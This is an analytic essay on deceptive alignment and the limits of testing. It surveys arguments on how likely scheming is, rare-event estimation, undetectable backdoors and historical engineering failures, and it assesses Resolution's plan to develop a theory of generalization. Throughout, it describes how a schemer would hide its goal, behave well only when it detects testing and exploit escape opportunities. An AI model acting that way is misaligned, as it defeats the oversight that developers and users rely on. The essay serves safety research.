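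Sampling has a limit even when a model isn't deceptive. If the model fails with probability p on each use, the chance of seeing no failure in 10,000 independent tests is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.0003. So 10,000 tests without a failure show, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.03 percent, which still allows 300,000 failures in a billion uses. Lowering the bound to one failure in a billion would take about 3 billion tests without a failure. These calculations assume that the tests resemble actual use, but a deceptive system behaves differently in the very situations where actual use differs from the tests.

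Some proofs leave a similar gap. UK AISI notes that certain oversight methods, including a form of debate, guarantee honesty in all but a small fraction ε of cases. If ε is 0.001, a million answers could include 1,000 dishonest ones. A deceptive model could give those dishonest answers to the questions that matter most, whereas an error-prone model's would probably be scattered. UK AISI therefore asks whether developers can restrict what a system is able to do in the remaining cases.

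### Why deception might be the default

If tests don't change the odds that a model is deceptive, we have only the odds from before testing to rely on. A theory of inductive bias could help by letting us estimate how often training produces deceptive models instead of guessing.

Hubinger argues in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, that training favors deception by default. He measures the strength of this bias in bits, each of which doubles the odds of deception. If the bias is 10 bits, deceptive solutions are about 1,000 times as likely as aligned ones, and he thinks a fairly simple change to training might overcome that. If it is 10,000 bits, developers may have to rebuild the training process. He doesn't claim to know which number is closer to the truth.

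He assumes that training is demanding enough that any successful model must understand what its developers want. Three kinds of model could then do equally well:

- An internally aligned model has the intended goal built into it.
- A corrigibly aligned model has a pointer to what the developers want and works out the goal from that.
- A deceptively aligned model has some other long-term goal and does what the developers want in order to get through training.

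Internally aligned, corrigibly aligned and deceptive models need about the same knowledge of the world and ability to plan, so they differ mainly in how much information it takes to specify their goals. An internally aligned model has to store the whole intended goal, and a corrigibly aligned model needs a precise pointer to it. A deceptive model can store something as simple as "gold coins, over the long term". The simplicity argument is that as the intended goal becomes more complicated, only the deceptive model's description stays short. The closely related counting argument is that almost any long-term goal could motivate deception, whereas few goals make an honest model perform well.

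Both arguments fit the case where training reliably finds about the same solution. Hubinger also considers the case where the result depends on the path training takes. A network first learns rough substitutes for the intended goal, such as "go right", and correcting them takes many steps, each of which improves performance a little. Meanwhile, the network learns about the world, including how training works. If training then makes one of the rough goals long-term, performance jumps, because using everything the network knows about what training rewards now serves that goal. From then on, there is little training pressure to correct the goal.

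David Wheaton disputes this order of events in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*. He argues that a pre-trained language model will understand the intended goal before it has long-term goals of its own, so training will probably align it first.

In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith (2023) defines a schemer as a model that performs well in training as a way to gain power later. He estimates a probability of about 25 percent that ordinary training methods would make a somewhat better-than-human model a schemer, assuming the model pursues goals coherently and understands its own situation. He relies on a "hazy" counting argument, which holds that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so without an account of why training would avoid them all, the possibility deserves substantial weight. He doesn't rely on a strict count of possible goals, because training might prefer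 one kind of model even if another kind is far more numerous.

Carlsmith also sees a reason that training might disfavor schemers. A schemer has to work out that performing well serves its goal, keep checking for a chance to escape, and avoid falling for traps. He guesses that the disadvantage of this extra reasoning outweighs the advantage of having a simpler goal, an advantage he considers tiny. Even if a model had 2^50 concepts that could serve as goals, 50 bits would be enough to specify any one of them. At one parameter per bit, that is 50 of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model.

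But saving a small share of the model's capacity could still make a goal much more likely. If each extra bit halves a network's probability, as in the compression bounds, saving 50 bits makes a goal about a quadrillion times as likely. Carlsmith and Hubinger could therefore agree on the size of the saving and still disagree completely about what training will produce.

Hubinger accepts that deceptive models need extra computation, but doubts that this need will prevent them from arising. He cites translation models that performed worst on new text when they were about the smallest size that could fit the training data. Developers who want good performance will therefore choose larger models, which have spare computation.

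### The same argument predicts overfitting

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalize. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit the training data has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions get nearly every other problem wrong. A counting argument would therefore predict that the network fails on new problems, but the network generalized.

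Networks can represent the bad functions, so an inability to represent them doesn't explain this either. In an experiment that Belrose and Pope cite, researchers deliberately trained networks to fit their training data and fail on everything else. These networks classified less than 53 percent of new examples correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Ordinary training produced a network nearby in parameter space that classified 98.5 percent correctly.

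Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when we have no reason to favor any. The resulting probability depends on how we divide up the outcomes. Dividing them into "the model schemes" and "the model doesn't" gives a 50 percent chance of scheming, while dividing them by the model's possible goals gives nearly 100 percent.

They also reject the idea that a network stores its goal separately from the machinery that pursues it. Training a whole network for its task usually works better than assembling reusable parts, so they expect networks to learn a collection of habits that different contexts activate. If so, "the length of the goal's description" may not refer to anything in the network. Hubinger says his division into world model, planner and goal is an illustration that may not match real models, but his simplicity argument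 is much harder to apply without it.

Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

Hubinger answers, and several commenters on their post agree, that we should count parameter settings or programs instead of functions, because far more of them produce simple functions, as Skalse also argued. With this count, the argument correctly predicts that networks generalize. One commenter adds that counting and simplicity are then two versions of the same argument, and that both still favor deception.

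This answer defends the argument against the parody, but the argument's conclusion now depends almost entirely on the probability given to each possibility. Nobody has calculated these probabilities for honest and deceptive models. Another commenter asked what counting adds once we weight the possibilities this way. *counting arguments in ai safety*, a post from May 2026, describes the general form as an inference that holds "absent any strong reason" to expect the rarer outcome. We are therefore back to our original question of whether training's inductive bias provides such a reason.

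The parody doesn't justify a figure of 0.1 percent either. Successful generalization shows that training favors some functions over others, but a schemer also generalizes well in the ordinary sense. It gives good answers to new questions similar to those in training, because bad answers would expose it. We need evidence that training disfavors schemers in particular.

Belrose and Pope briefly argue that networks are biased toward functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behavior abruptly in response to subtle signs that it has escaped supervision. This is reasonable, but the fine-tuning experiments weaken it. For example, after training on some insecure code, Dubiński and colleagues' GPT-4o models gave far more misaligned answers when they had to answer with a Python string. Ordinary training can evidently produce models whose behavior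 changes greatly in response to a small cue, though this cue was much more obvious than a real opportunity to escape would be, and the models had no apparent plan.

### Can anyone measure the bias?

Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, uses deceptive alignment as the classic example of two models that behave identically in training and differently afterward. SLT offers a way to compare them. At equal loss, if we ignore the smaller terms in the free energy, the odds in favor of the solution with the lower local learning coefficient are

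odds ≈ n^Δλ

where n is the number of training examples and Δλ is the difference between the two coefficients. With a million examples, a difference of 1 gives odds of a million to one.

If the theory applies to real training, it could therefore give a decisive answer, but only with very accurate measurements. The simulated mouse's policies had estimated coefficients in the hundreds, so an error of less than 1 percent could reverse a prediction when the true difference is 1. Researchers would also need an honest and a deceptive network to measure. They could train a deceptive one on purpose, but it might be more or less complex than any that ordinary training would produce.

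UK AISI's list of open problems includes whether the local learning coefficient can predict sudden changes in a model's honesty. The bracket-matching experiments come closest to measuring a relevant bias, because they show that such coefficients can track which of two equally good rules a network learns. But neither rule involves a model of the training process or a plan for what to do afterward.

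Experiments could at least measure some of what deception requires. UK AISI suggests that deceptive goals probably depend on length generalization, in which a model extends what it has learned to longer sequences than it trained on, and out-of-context generalization, in which it uses facts from its training data that don't appear in the prompt. A model that couldn't connect what it had read about AI training with its own situation would be a poor candidate for deceptive alignment, though being able to make that connection wouldn't show that it had a hidden goal.

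### Estimating rare failures

Another approach is to estimate the chance of a bad output even when it is too rare to appear in tests. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), from the Alignment Research Center, defines the problem as estimating

Pr over x drawn from D of [C(M(x)) = 1]

Here D is a distribution of inputs, M is the model, and C is a check that returns 1 if the output is bad. With n random inputs, we can estimate probabilities larger than about 1/n by counting bad outputs. For much smaller probabilities, the count is almost always zero, whether the true value is 10^−10 or 10^−20.

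Importance sampling can estimate probabilities too small to measure by simple counting. We draw inputs from a different distribution that makes the bad output more common, then correct for the change. Suppose the inputs that trigger it are a million times as common in the new distribution as in D. If 10 of 10,000 samples produce the bad output, we count each as a millionth of an occurrence, and the estimate is 10/10,000 × 10^−6, or one in a billion. This works only if we can find some of the inputs that cause the failure. Another method, extrapolating from the model's internal activity, doesn't require finding any. In tests, importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation, and both were more accurate than simple counting.

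*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. An event with a probability of 10^−8 might consist of eight stages, each with a 1 in 10 chance once the previous stage has occurred. A few thousand samples per stage could replace billions of direct tests. The paper also introduces a scoring rule for comparing estimators, which is necessary because auditors miss a danger if an estimate is too low and waste time if it is too high.

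Both papers estimate how often a model's top choice for the next token will be one particular token. Sabotage takes many tokens and can't be checked so simply. The choice of D is a bigger obstacle. If a model misbehaves only when it has a real chance to escape, and D contains no such situations, then the probability of misbehavior on D is zero. A perfect estimator would return zero, and the model would look safe.

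In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from tests to much larger numbers of uses. For each test prompt, they estimate the probability that the model will produce a harmful behavior, even if it usually doesn't. They then predict how the largest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts, using extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood. Their forecasts worked for up to about a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested.

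This method is useful for a company that tests thousands of prompts and will serve millions. But it assumes that the riskiest prompts in use continue a pattern already visible in the tests. A deceptive model might break that pattern by abruptly changing its behavior when it meets its first real opportunity.

### Limits on detection

In some cases, no practical test can find a hidden behavior. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a dishonest developer who plants a secret trigger in a classifier. The trigger works like a digital signature, and anyone with the secret key can alter an input slightly so that the classifier gives a chosen answer. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. For some simple kinds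 of network, inspecting all the weights doesn't help either.

This rules out a detector that works on every possible network, but it isn't obvious why gradient descent would build a digital signature into a model. A deceptive model that arises in ordinary training would have to recognize its opportunities from evidence about the world, such as weak supervision or access to its own weights, and developers can fake that evidence. Carlsmith suggests making real opportunities harder to distinguish from traps, which would force a schemer to spend more effort on checking. This would not be a guarantee, since a cautious enough schemer could pass up every doubtful opportunity.

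### Preventing a goal that nobody can detect

A theory of typical training runs might still help, because it could help developers prevent a deceptive goal from forming. Suppose we knew that a training recipe produces a deceptive model in 1 run out of 1,000. Testing a finished model might not give us a better estimate, but this one would already cover the model's behavior in rare situations, because it is the probability that the model has a hidden goal at all. A developer who used the recipe 20 times would have about a 2 percent chance of producing at least one deceptive model. An average over training runs can therefore limit the risk of one kind of worst case, although an honest model could still fail on unusual inputs for other reasons.

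UK AISI roughly shares this view, calling understanding and steering inductive biases the most practical way to prevent deceptive misalignment because the most advanced models are hard to interpret once they are in use. Hubinger also thinks developers will have to change the biases of training, not just add more test cases.

Prevention has an advantage over detection early in training, when a network doesn't yet understand its situation and can't hide anything on purpose. Carlsmith points out that training during this period penalizes any goal that leads the network to give up reward. He suggests intensive adversarial training at this stage, as well as training on shorter tasks. It is hard to know when the period ends. Alarms during training might help, but a language model may understand a good deal about its situation before fine-tuning begins.

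Researchers also can't get the figure of 1 in 1,000 by counting deceptive models among those that pass every test. They would have to derive it from a theory checked on smaller systems whose goals they could verify. Such a theory would be of little use to someone who receives a finished model with no record of its training. They would have to examine the model's internals or limit what it can do.

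## Historical cases of engineering ahead of theory

Developers already train very capable networks without a theory that could predict their goals. Engineers have often built things before they had a theory of them, and people on both sides of the argument about theory point to this history for support. Many of them cite the steam engine.

### Alchemy, Watt and Carnot

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht won an award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for an influential older paper. In his acceptance speech, Rahimi said machine learning had become alchemy. According to Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), he meant that the field relied more and more on tricks that work well but are very poorly understood.

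In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun called Rahimi's criticism insulting and wrong. He argued that inventions almost always come before the theory that explains them, citing the telescope, the steam engine, the airplane, radio and the computer. He compared attacking the field for lacking a theory to criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot, the engineer whose work led to thermodynamics. He also said that demanding theory had done harm, because researchers abandoned neural networks for over ten years partly because they lacked proofs that training would converge.

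Rahimi and LeCun disagreed less than these quotations suggest. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi accepted that alchemical methods are important and said he was asking for simple experiments and theorems that newcomers could learn from. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), he and Recht wrote that by "rigor" they mainly meant better experiments, and that they didn't want the field to innovate more slowly. The two sides were arguing about how to make researchers productive, so we can learn little from either position about preventing disasters.

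LeCun's list also depends on which theory he pairs with each invention. Radio came before information theory, but after Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, which predicted radio waves. Alan Turing described a general-purpose computer mathematically in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic one. The steam engine is a better example of engineering ahead of theory, but its history doesn't support either side as clearly as each side suggests.

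### Exploding boilers

Watt's engines used steam at only 5 to 15 pounds per square inch. Higher pressure would have made them more powerful and economical, but he opposed it because he expected explosions. Although he had no adequate theory, he kept to pressures that engineers had experience with. In *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (1992; reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter*, 2021), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson used this history to warn programmers.

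James Watt's steam engine patent expired in 1800, and other engineers soon built high-pressure engines. One exploded at Greenwich in 1803. *Why programs fail and get hacked* (Yodaiken, 2005) quotes a historian's account that the boy trained to run the engine had gone to catch eels, and a labourer stopped it without releasing the safety valve.

In April 1817 a boiler exploded on a steamboat at Norwich, and Parliament appointed a committee to investigate. Hoogland uses this case to argue for theoretical research on AI safety. In his account, the explosion killed ten people, and the committee recommended better materials, safety valves and pressure tests, along with long-term research into the laws governing engines, which thermodynamics later supplied.

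The records support much of this, but not the request for research. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, gives eleven deaths. Partington, in *An historical and descriptive account of the steam engine*, printed the committee's report in 1822, and it doesn't ask for any theoretical work. The report says that the means of preventing such accidents "are simple and easy":

- Boilers on passenger steamboats should be made of wrought iron or copper.
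- An engineer should inspect and test each boiler before the boat carries passengers.
- Each boiler should have two safety valves, one of them out of the engine operator's reach.
- The valves should open at no more than a third of the pressure used in the test, and no more than a sixth of the boiler's calculated strength.
- Anyone who adds weight to a valve should pay a penalty.

The committee blamed the Norwich explosion on poor construction and an overloaded valve. A witness explained that someone had replaced one wrought-iron end of the boiler with cast iron, which is brittle. The House of Commons then blocked the resulting bill in a customary way, by postponing it for three months.

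The engineers who testified also knew that a boiler could pass a test and still be dangerous. John Taylor described a cast-iron boiler that had held 100 pounds per square inch in a test with water and usually ran at about 40. It broke under less than 20 pounds of steam, because heat had made the iron expand unevenly. The water test had not checked the effect of heat. Another witness, Timothy Bramah, warned that testing a boiler at too high a pressure could weaken it.

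### What made boilers safer

Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines in 1824, and Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson developed it into thermodynamics around 1850. In modern notation, the greatest fraction of heat that an engine can turn into work is

1 − T_cold / T_hot

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. If steam enters at 100 °C and leaves at 40 °C, the limit is 16 percent. At 180 °C, which requires about ten times atmospheric pressure, it is 31 percent. So the theory explained why high pressure was worth having, but it couldn't tell an engineer whether a particular boiler would hold.

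That depends on the strength of the metal. The stress around a thin cylindrical boiler is approximately

stress = pressure × radius / thickness

In a boiler four feet across with half-inch plates, a pressure of 100 pounds per square inch produces a stress of 4,800 pounds per square inch. Good wrought iron could withstand about ten times as much, but this calculation leaves out corrosion, weak joints and uneven heating.

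Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), credits scientific understanding with much of the improvement in boiler safety. She writes that safety devices had failed because engineers didn't understand what happened inside boilers, and that accident rates fell rapidly only once they did, well after the middle of the nineteenth century. But she adds that engineers had quickly learned a great deal about thermodynamics and the action of steam in the cylinder while boilers remained poorly understood. The science they needed was therefore about boilers rather than the thermodynamics that made Carnot famous.

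Research on boilers did help. The US Commissioner of Patents counted 233 steamboat explosions between 1816 and 1848, which killed 2,562 people. Leveson's 1992 paper recounts how the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia studied the causes for six years, partly with federal money. The Institute disproved several popular theories and produced guidelines for building safer boilers. It relied mostly on careful experiments, much like those Rahimi later asked for.

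The law seems to have mattered at least as much. Leveson's 1992 paper makes two comparisons between groups that had access to much the same science. In 1852 Congress passed a law on steamboat boilers that reduced accidents, but it passed no similar law for locomotive and factory boilers, which kept exploding. In 1905 boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain, which by then enforced high standards, and 383 in the United States. The United States had about twice Britain's population and probably more boilers, but a 27-fold difference is hard to explain that way. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers issued its first boiler code in 1915, about ninety years after Carnot's book.

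Some remedies needed almost no theory. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* describes an early Philadelphia inquiry that couldn't determine why boilers exploded but still recommended testing them and fitting a second, locked safety valve. The state legislature ignored the recommendations. Marten recommended inspection to British engineers in *On Steam Boiler Explosions* in 1866, half a century after the Norwich committee had.

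Better materials, inspection and understanding arrived together, and nobody has measured how much each contributed. But the timing suggests that thermodynamics contributed little directly, and that governments could have prevented many deaths with what engineers knew in 1817.

Simon and colleagues also cite the steam engine, a technology that led to a theory explaining much more than engines. This example supports their claim that a theory of deep learning will come, but that theory might not make AI safer. A theory of training could improve performance first, as Carnot's theory could with engines, and leave open which goals a network learns.

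### A bridge and an airliner

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed in November 1940, four months after it opened, in a wind of about 40 miles per hour. Its designers had a good theory of how a suspension bridge carries a steady load. According to that theory, long bridges needed less stiffness than engineers had thought, so the designers made the deck unusually narrow and shallow for its 2,800-foot span. But they treated the wind as a steady sideways push. When the deck began to twist, its motion changed the airflow in a way that twisted it further with each cycle. Aircraft engineers already knew about this effect, called flutter.

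Unlike engineers with no theory at all, the designers relied on a theory that worked well for the forces it covered, and it led them to a design that was vulnerable to a force it left out. No person died in the collapse. Engineers tested models of the replacement in a wind tunnel before it opened in 1950.

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, had a pressurized cabin that stretched slightly on every flight. Repeated stretching can crack metal at stresses it would easily survive once. Engineers knew about this effect, called fatigue, and de Havilland tested a section of the cabin, which survived more than 16,000 pressure cycles. Yet in 1954 two Comets broke up in the air after about 1,290 and 900 flights, killing 56 people.

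Investigators put a whole fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly pressurized it until it failed, after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. They also found that De Havilland's earlier test had been misleading because the company had first strained the same test section to about twice its working pressure. This permanently stretched the metal at the most highly stressed points and made it more resistant to fatigue, so the tested cabin was stronger than the ones the company sold. Bramah had warned that a severe test could also change a boiler, though by weakening it.

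### A reactor and a bomb

Theory was ahead of practice for the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, and the theory describes this chain reaction by k, the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the previous one. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

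The team could also measure how close the pile was to a self-sustaining reaction. With a steady source of neutrons, the count inside the pile is proportional to 1/(1 − k), so it is ten times as high at k = 0.99 as at k = 0.9. They had already built about thirty smaller piles. As they added layers of graphite and uranium to the full one, they plotted the inverse of the neutron count and extended the curve to zero to predict fairly accurately which layer would make the reaction self-sustaining. They combined a good theory with small steps and a warning signal that grew stronger as the pile neared that point.

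Even so, the theory failed to predict a problem in the next generation of reactors. In 1944 the first large reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, started up and then lost power within hours because xenon-135, one of its waste products, was absorbing neutrons far more strongly than anyone had expected. The engineers had left room for extra fuel as a precaution, and adding it overcame the problem.

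Physicists expected the hydrogen bomb in the Castle Bravo test on March 1, 1954, to release about 6 megatons of energy, but it released 15. They had assumed that lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium in the bomb's fuel, would contribute almost nothing. But when a fast enough neutron strikes lithium-7, the reaction produces tritium, another fusion fuel, and releases another neutron. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew later died.

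Nuclear physics was far more mature in 1954 than the theory of neural networks is now. The general equations used for Castle Bravo were sound, but the physicists had left one important reaction out of the calculation, and it increased the yield. The reaction missed at Hanford had reduced the power instead, so the direction of such an error is partly luck.

### Why the cases point in different directions

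| Case | Relation to earlier experience | What people could learn from the failure | When the missing knowledge came |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-pressure boilers | Pressures far above Watt's | Hundreds of explosions to study | Over several decades |
| Tacoma Narrows | Unusually slender deck | A filmed collapse with no human deaths | Already available in aeronautics |
| Comet | New combination of speed, altitude and pressure | Wreckage and intact aircraft to test | Within months |
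| Chicago reactor | Small, measured steps | No failure | Mostly beforehand |
| Castle Bravo | New fuel at full scale | Measurements of the explosion | Soon after the test |

Engineers can do without a theory for a long time if each failure is limited and they can find its cause. Boiler makers had decades of such failures but did not learn from many of them. If a single AI system could do irreversible harm, developers might not get a second attempt. Many current AI failures, such as those that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, are recoverable, so engineers can still learn a good deal from them.

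Staying close to tested designs also reduces the need for theory. Leveson's 1992 paper contrasts two computer systems for shutting down nuclear reactors. The Canadian one had about 6,000 lines of simple code, which its builders could check with both formal methods and testing. The British one had 100,000 lines and was beyond what formal methods could verify. AI developers could similarly take smaller steps, but the loss doesn't respond to the danger they care about, so they would need a measure that does, as Fermi's neutron count did.

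In these cases, the missing theory took anywhere from months to decades to develop. Whether AI developers have that much time is a separate question.

The most important difference for inner alignment is that none of these artifacts could change its behavior in response to being inspected. Taylor's boiler and the Comet's cabin gave misleading test results, but an investigator who reproduced the right conditions could find the fault. A deceptively aligned model might behave well because it detected that it was being investigated.

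Volkswagen's diesel cars are a closer comparison. Until 2015 the company sold them with software that detected the official emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. Researchers uncovered the problem by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, where the software didn't detect a test. Better tests can expose this kind of evasion, at least when the cues that trigger it are fairly simple. A more capable system might use cues that its developers don't know about.

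Cryptography is a stronger case for theory. Windows on Theory compares cryptography before Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s and Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman's in the 1970s to alchemy. A broken cipher can look sound because the people reading the messages keep quiet. Germany used its Enigma machines throughout the Second World War while the Allies read many of the messages. Users can't learn from failures they don't notice, so they need an argument that covers attacks they haven't seen. Modern cryptographers supply such arguments by stating what an attacker can do and proving that a break would require solving a problem believed to be hard. But they can choose designs that make these proofs possible, whereas AI developers have to analyze whatever training produces.

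We can't estimate from these cases how often engineering without theory goes wrong. LeCun chose inventions that succeeded, and Hoogland and Leveson chose one that killed people. The bridge, the airliner and the bomb are famous because they failed. People rarely mention technologies that worked safely for decades before anyone explained them. Aspirin, for example, went on sale in 1899, and John Vane discovered its main mechanism in 1971. To estimate the rate of failure, a historian would have to list technologies without knowing how they turned out, then record what engineers understood when they first used each one widely and how much harm followed.

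## Whether the science can arrive in time

Some engineers in these historical cases waited decades for the theory they lacked. AI researchers may have far less time. In June 2026 Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at UK AISI, told Tom Reed on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he expects superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, in roughly two to three years. Irving co-founded Resolution, which hopes to develop enough theory before then. Many researchers doubt that anyone can, for several reasons.

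### Decades of theory with few results

Researchers have looked for a theory of neural networks for decades, yet developers still train their largest models mostly by trial and error. Skeptics, including Chan in his review of learning mechanics, see little practical benefit from this work. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning began to succeed in practice only recently, so theorists had little to explain before then. For instance, the growing similarity between language and vision models became visible only in the last few years of scaling. They add that the field is now much bigger, that theorists can test ideas quickly, and that major sciences have usually taken several decades to develop.

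These replies make eventual success more plausible, but they do little to show that it will come in time. Simon and colleagues list ten open problems that they expect a theory to solve in the next decade. One is whether networks favor functions that are simple in some precise sense, and if so, which sense. A theoretical ranking of the goals a network might learn would depend on the answer. If the answer comes in 2036, researchers will still have to connect it to dispositions such as honesty. Resolution concedes that none of the existing nonprofits working on alignment theory has yet affected how developers train the most advanced models.

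### Irregular networks and changing methods

Networks may also be too irregular for a theory to cover in the detail that safety requires. Neel Nanda, who helped reverse-engineer the network that grokked modular addition, now leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team. In late 2025 the team announced that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability". According to the team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, progress on the ambitious work had been disappointing, and most existing techniques worked poorly on the behavior that now matters, such as large models acting in complex environments.

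*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites a case where Anthropic studied whether a Claude model could tell it was being tested. Pushing the model's internal activity in one direction worked better than more complex methods. In a podcast interview quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda saw no realistic way to understand enough of a model to give robust guarantees, and blamed "complexities and messiness". Robert Wiblin, introducing the interview, wrote that interpretability's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

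Simon and colleagues answer that theories of small parts of deep learning can be useful even if nobody can explain a whole model. Their examples include µP and methods of data attribution based on the neural tangent kernel. This seems right, but it doesn't fully answer Nanda's doubts about guarantees. His argument is strong against worst-case assurance but much weaker against rankings and forecasts. His team measures its progress on tasks such as predicting which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behavior, or preventing emergent misalignment without changing the training data. These are problems about generalization, so the team is still pursuing prediction even though it has given up on complete explanations.

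Another worry is that a theory may describe methods developers have already abandoned. Simon and colleagues don't address this directly, but their evidence of universal behavior suggests a reply. Convolutional networks and transformers perform about equally well on images when they have the same compute, data and training recipe. Many kinds of images, sounds and text also share statistical patterns. A theory built on these common features could still apply after a change of architecture.

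This reply works better for pre-training than for dispositions, which depend heavily on later training. Irving points out that the leading companies already use quite different methods of character training, the stage that shapes a model's personality and values. A theory of one company's method might not apply to another's, or to the same company's method a year later.

### Would a theory speed up capabilities more than safety?

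A successful theory would almost certainly make AI more capable too. Simon and colleagues list better performance for the same compute and data among its practical aims. The record so far gives reason to worry, since µP reduces the compute needed to tune large models but does not directly affect their goals.

The best counterargument is that capability researchers need theory less. If an experiment produces a weak model, they see the poor scores and try again. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) points out that alignment researchers lack this kind of feedback, because nobody can safely test whether a dangerous system would do serious harm if given the chance. We should therefore expect theory to help alignment more than it helps capabilities.

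But helping alignment somewhat more than capabilities may not be enough. Suppose alignment needs ten more years and superintelligence is three years away. If a theory cut the time to alignment to four years and the time to superintelligence to two, alignment would still come two years too late.

### Could testing and repair be enough?

Perhaps developers can manage without the theory. Irving describes the leading companies' plans as a mix of character training, scalable oversight and close monitoring, and he thinks this could work. He recalls that when he and Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, were both at OpenAI, Amodei argued that a model trained on good behavior would keep behaving well as developers scaled it up.

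Irving trusts generalization less. He expects a "phase shift" when models become better than their human supervisors, and all the companies' evidence comes from before that point. He gives the example of Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from around 2022 that had learned to avoid racist answers to factual questions. After the team trained it on some poetry, it readily wrote horribly racist poems. DeepMind could notice this and change the data, but developers might not get that chance after a serious enough failure by a superintelligence.

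Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take this argument furthest in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow AI systems without understanding them, and that nobody would survive a first failure with superintelligence to learn from it. They want a worldwide halt because they don't expect research to catch up while developers keep racing.

One reply is that developers can move in small steps, as Fermi did with his reactor. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, a trusted model may be able to help people check the next one. This is a reasonable hope, but the first model has to be trustworthy, and every later check has to be good enough. This approach also relies on AI to do much of the alignment research, as does Resolution's plan.

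### Resolution's bet

Researchers from UK AISI and Timaeus launched Resolution in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Their launch post included the heading "Alignment is not on track", although in the text they wrote only that it was unclear whether alignment was on track. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark used the heading as his headline in *Import AI 461* and agreed that developers need better alignment techniques before AI systems start building large parts of their successors.

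The founders want to have principled reasons, before anyone trains a superintelligence, to expect that good behavior in controlled situations will carry over to situations nobody can control. RESI, a new institute whose founders include cryptographers, shares this goal and wants to specify safety properties in advance and design systems that provably have them.

Resolution has a $160 million grant from the philanthropy Coefficient Giving, its only funder so far. The base is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much compute the work needs. The total is more than a thousand times Timaeus's first grant. The money will pay for researchers, AI models to assist them, and small and medium-sized experiments, but not large training runs.

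Resolution plans to pursue several lines of research at once because it knows of none that is highly likely to succeed on its own. If it pursued five lines, each with an independent 15 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 56 percent. If all five depended on the same doubtful assumption, that chance could be close to 15 percent. This calculation leaves out partial successes, which the founders hope will fill gaps in other areas.

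The plan depends on automation. Simon and colleagues consider the objection that AI will understand itself before people do, but expect breakthroughs to come from people working with AI. Irving thinks theory may be unusually easy to automate, since models can propose conjectures, search for counterexamples, run numerical experiments and verify proofs. Researchers can use proofs as well as experiments to filter out false progress. Resolution cites the recent disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, as evidence that this is now possible.

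A valid proof shows only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. In the study of generalization, the hard part is often deciding whether the assumptions describe a real network, or how to define a quantity that corresponds to honesty. Resolution acknowledges that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that current models lack the judgment of the best human researchers. It says it is not confident that automation will work in time.

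### How automated research could mislead

This judgment matters because Bowkis and colleagues worry that AIs doing alignment research could produce a convincing but wrong case that the next model is safe, even if they aren't trying to sabotage anything. Many alignment research tasks, such as deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a large one, have no clear standard of success, and people judge them unreliably. Training an AI on human approval of such work teaches it to make the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch.

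Combining the results is also difficult. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a new model is scheming, and ten papers each report a reassuring result that a safe model would always produce and a scheming one would produce half the time. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 1 in 9,000. But suppose they all rely on the same theory of how models behave. If that theory has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and the papers would then report the same results whether or not the model was scheming, the chance of scheming falls only to about 1 in 90. AI researchers that share weights and training data may produce many papers that share hidden assumptions in this way.

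Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train AI for such work. One is to improve human supervision through methods such as debate. The other is to train the AI on tasks that people can check, and rely on its skill carrying over to tasks they can't. The second way requires knowing how the training will generalize, so automating the science of generalization partly depends on already having it.

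The circularity is only partial, because people can check some of the work, such as proofs and experiments on small networks with known answers. Automation could speed up that work first. The warning still deserves attention, particularly since two of its four authors, Irving and Jacob Pfau, are on Resolution's founding team.

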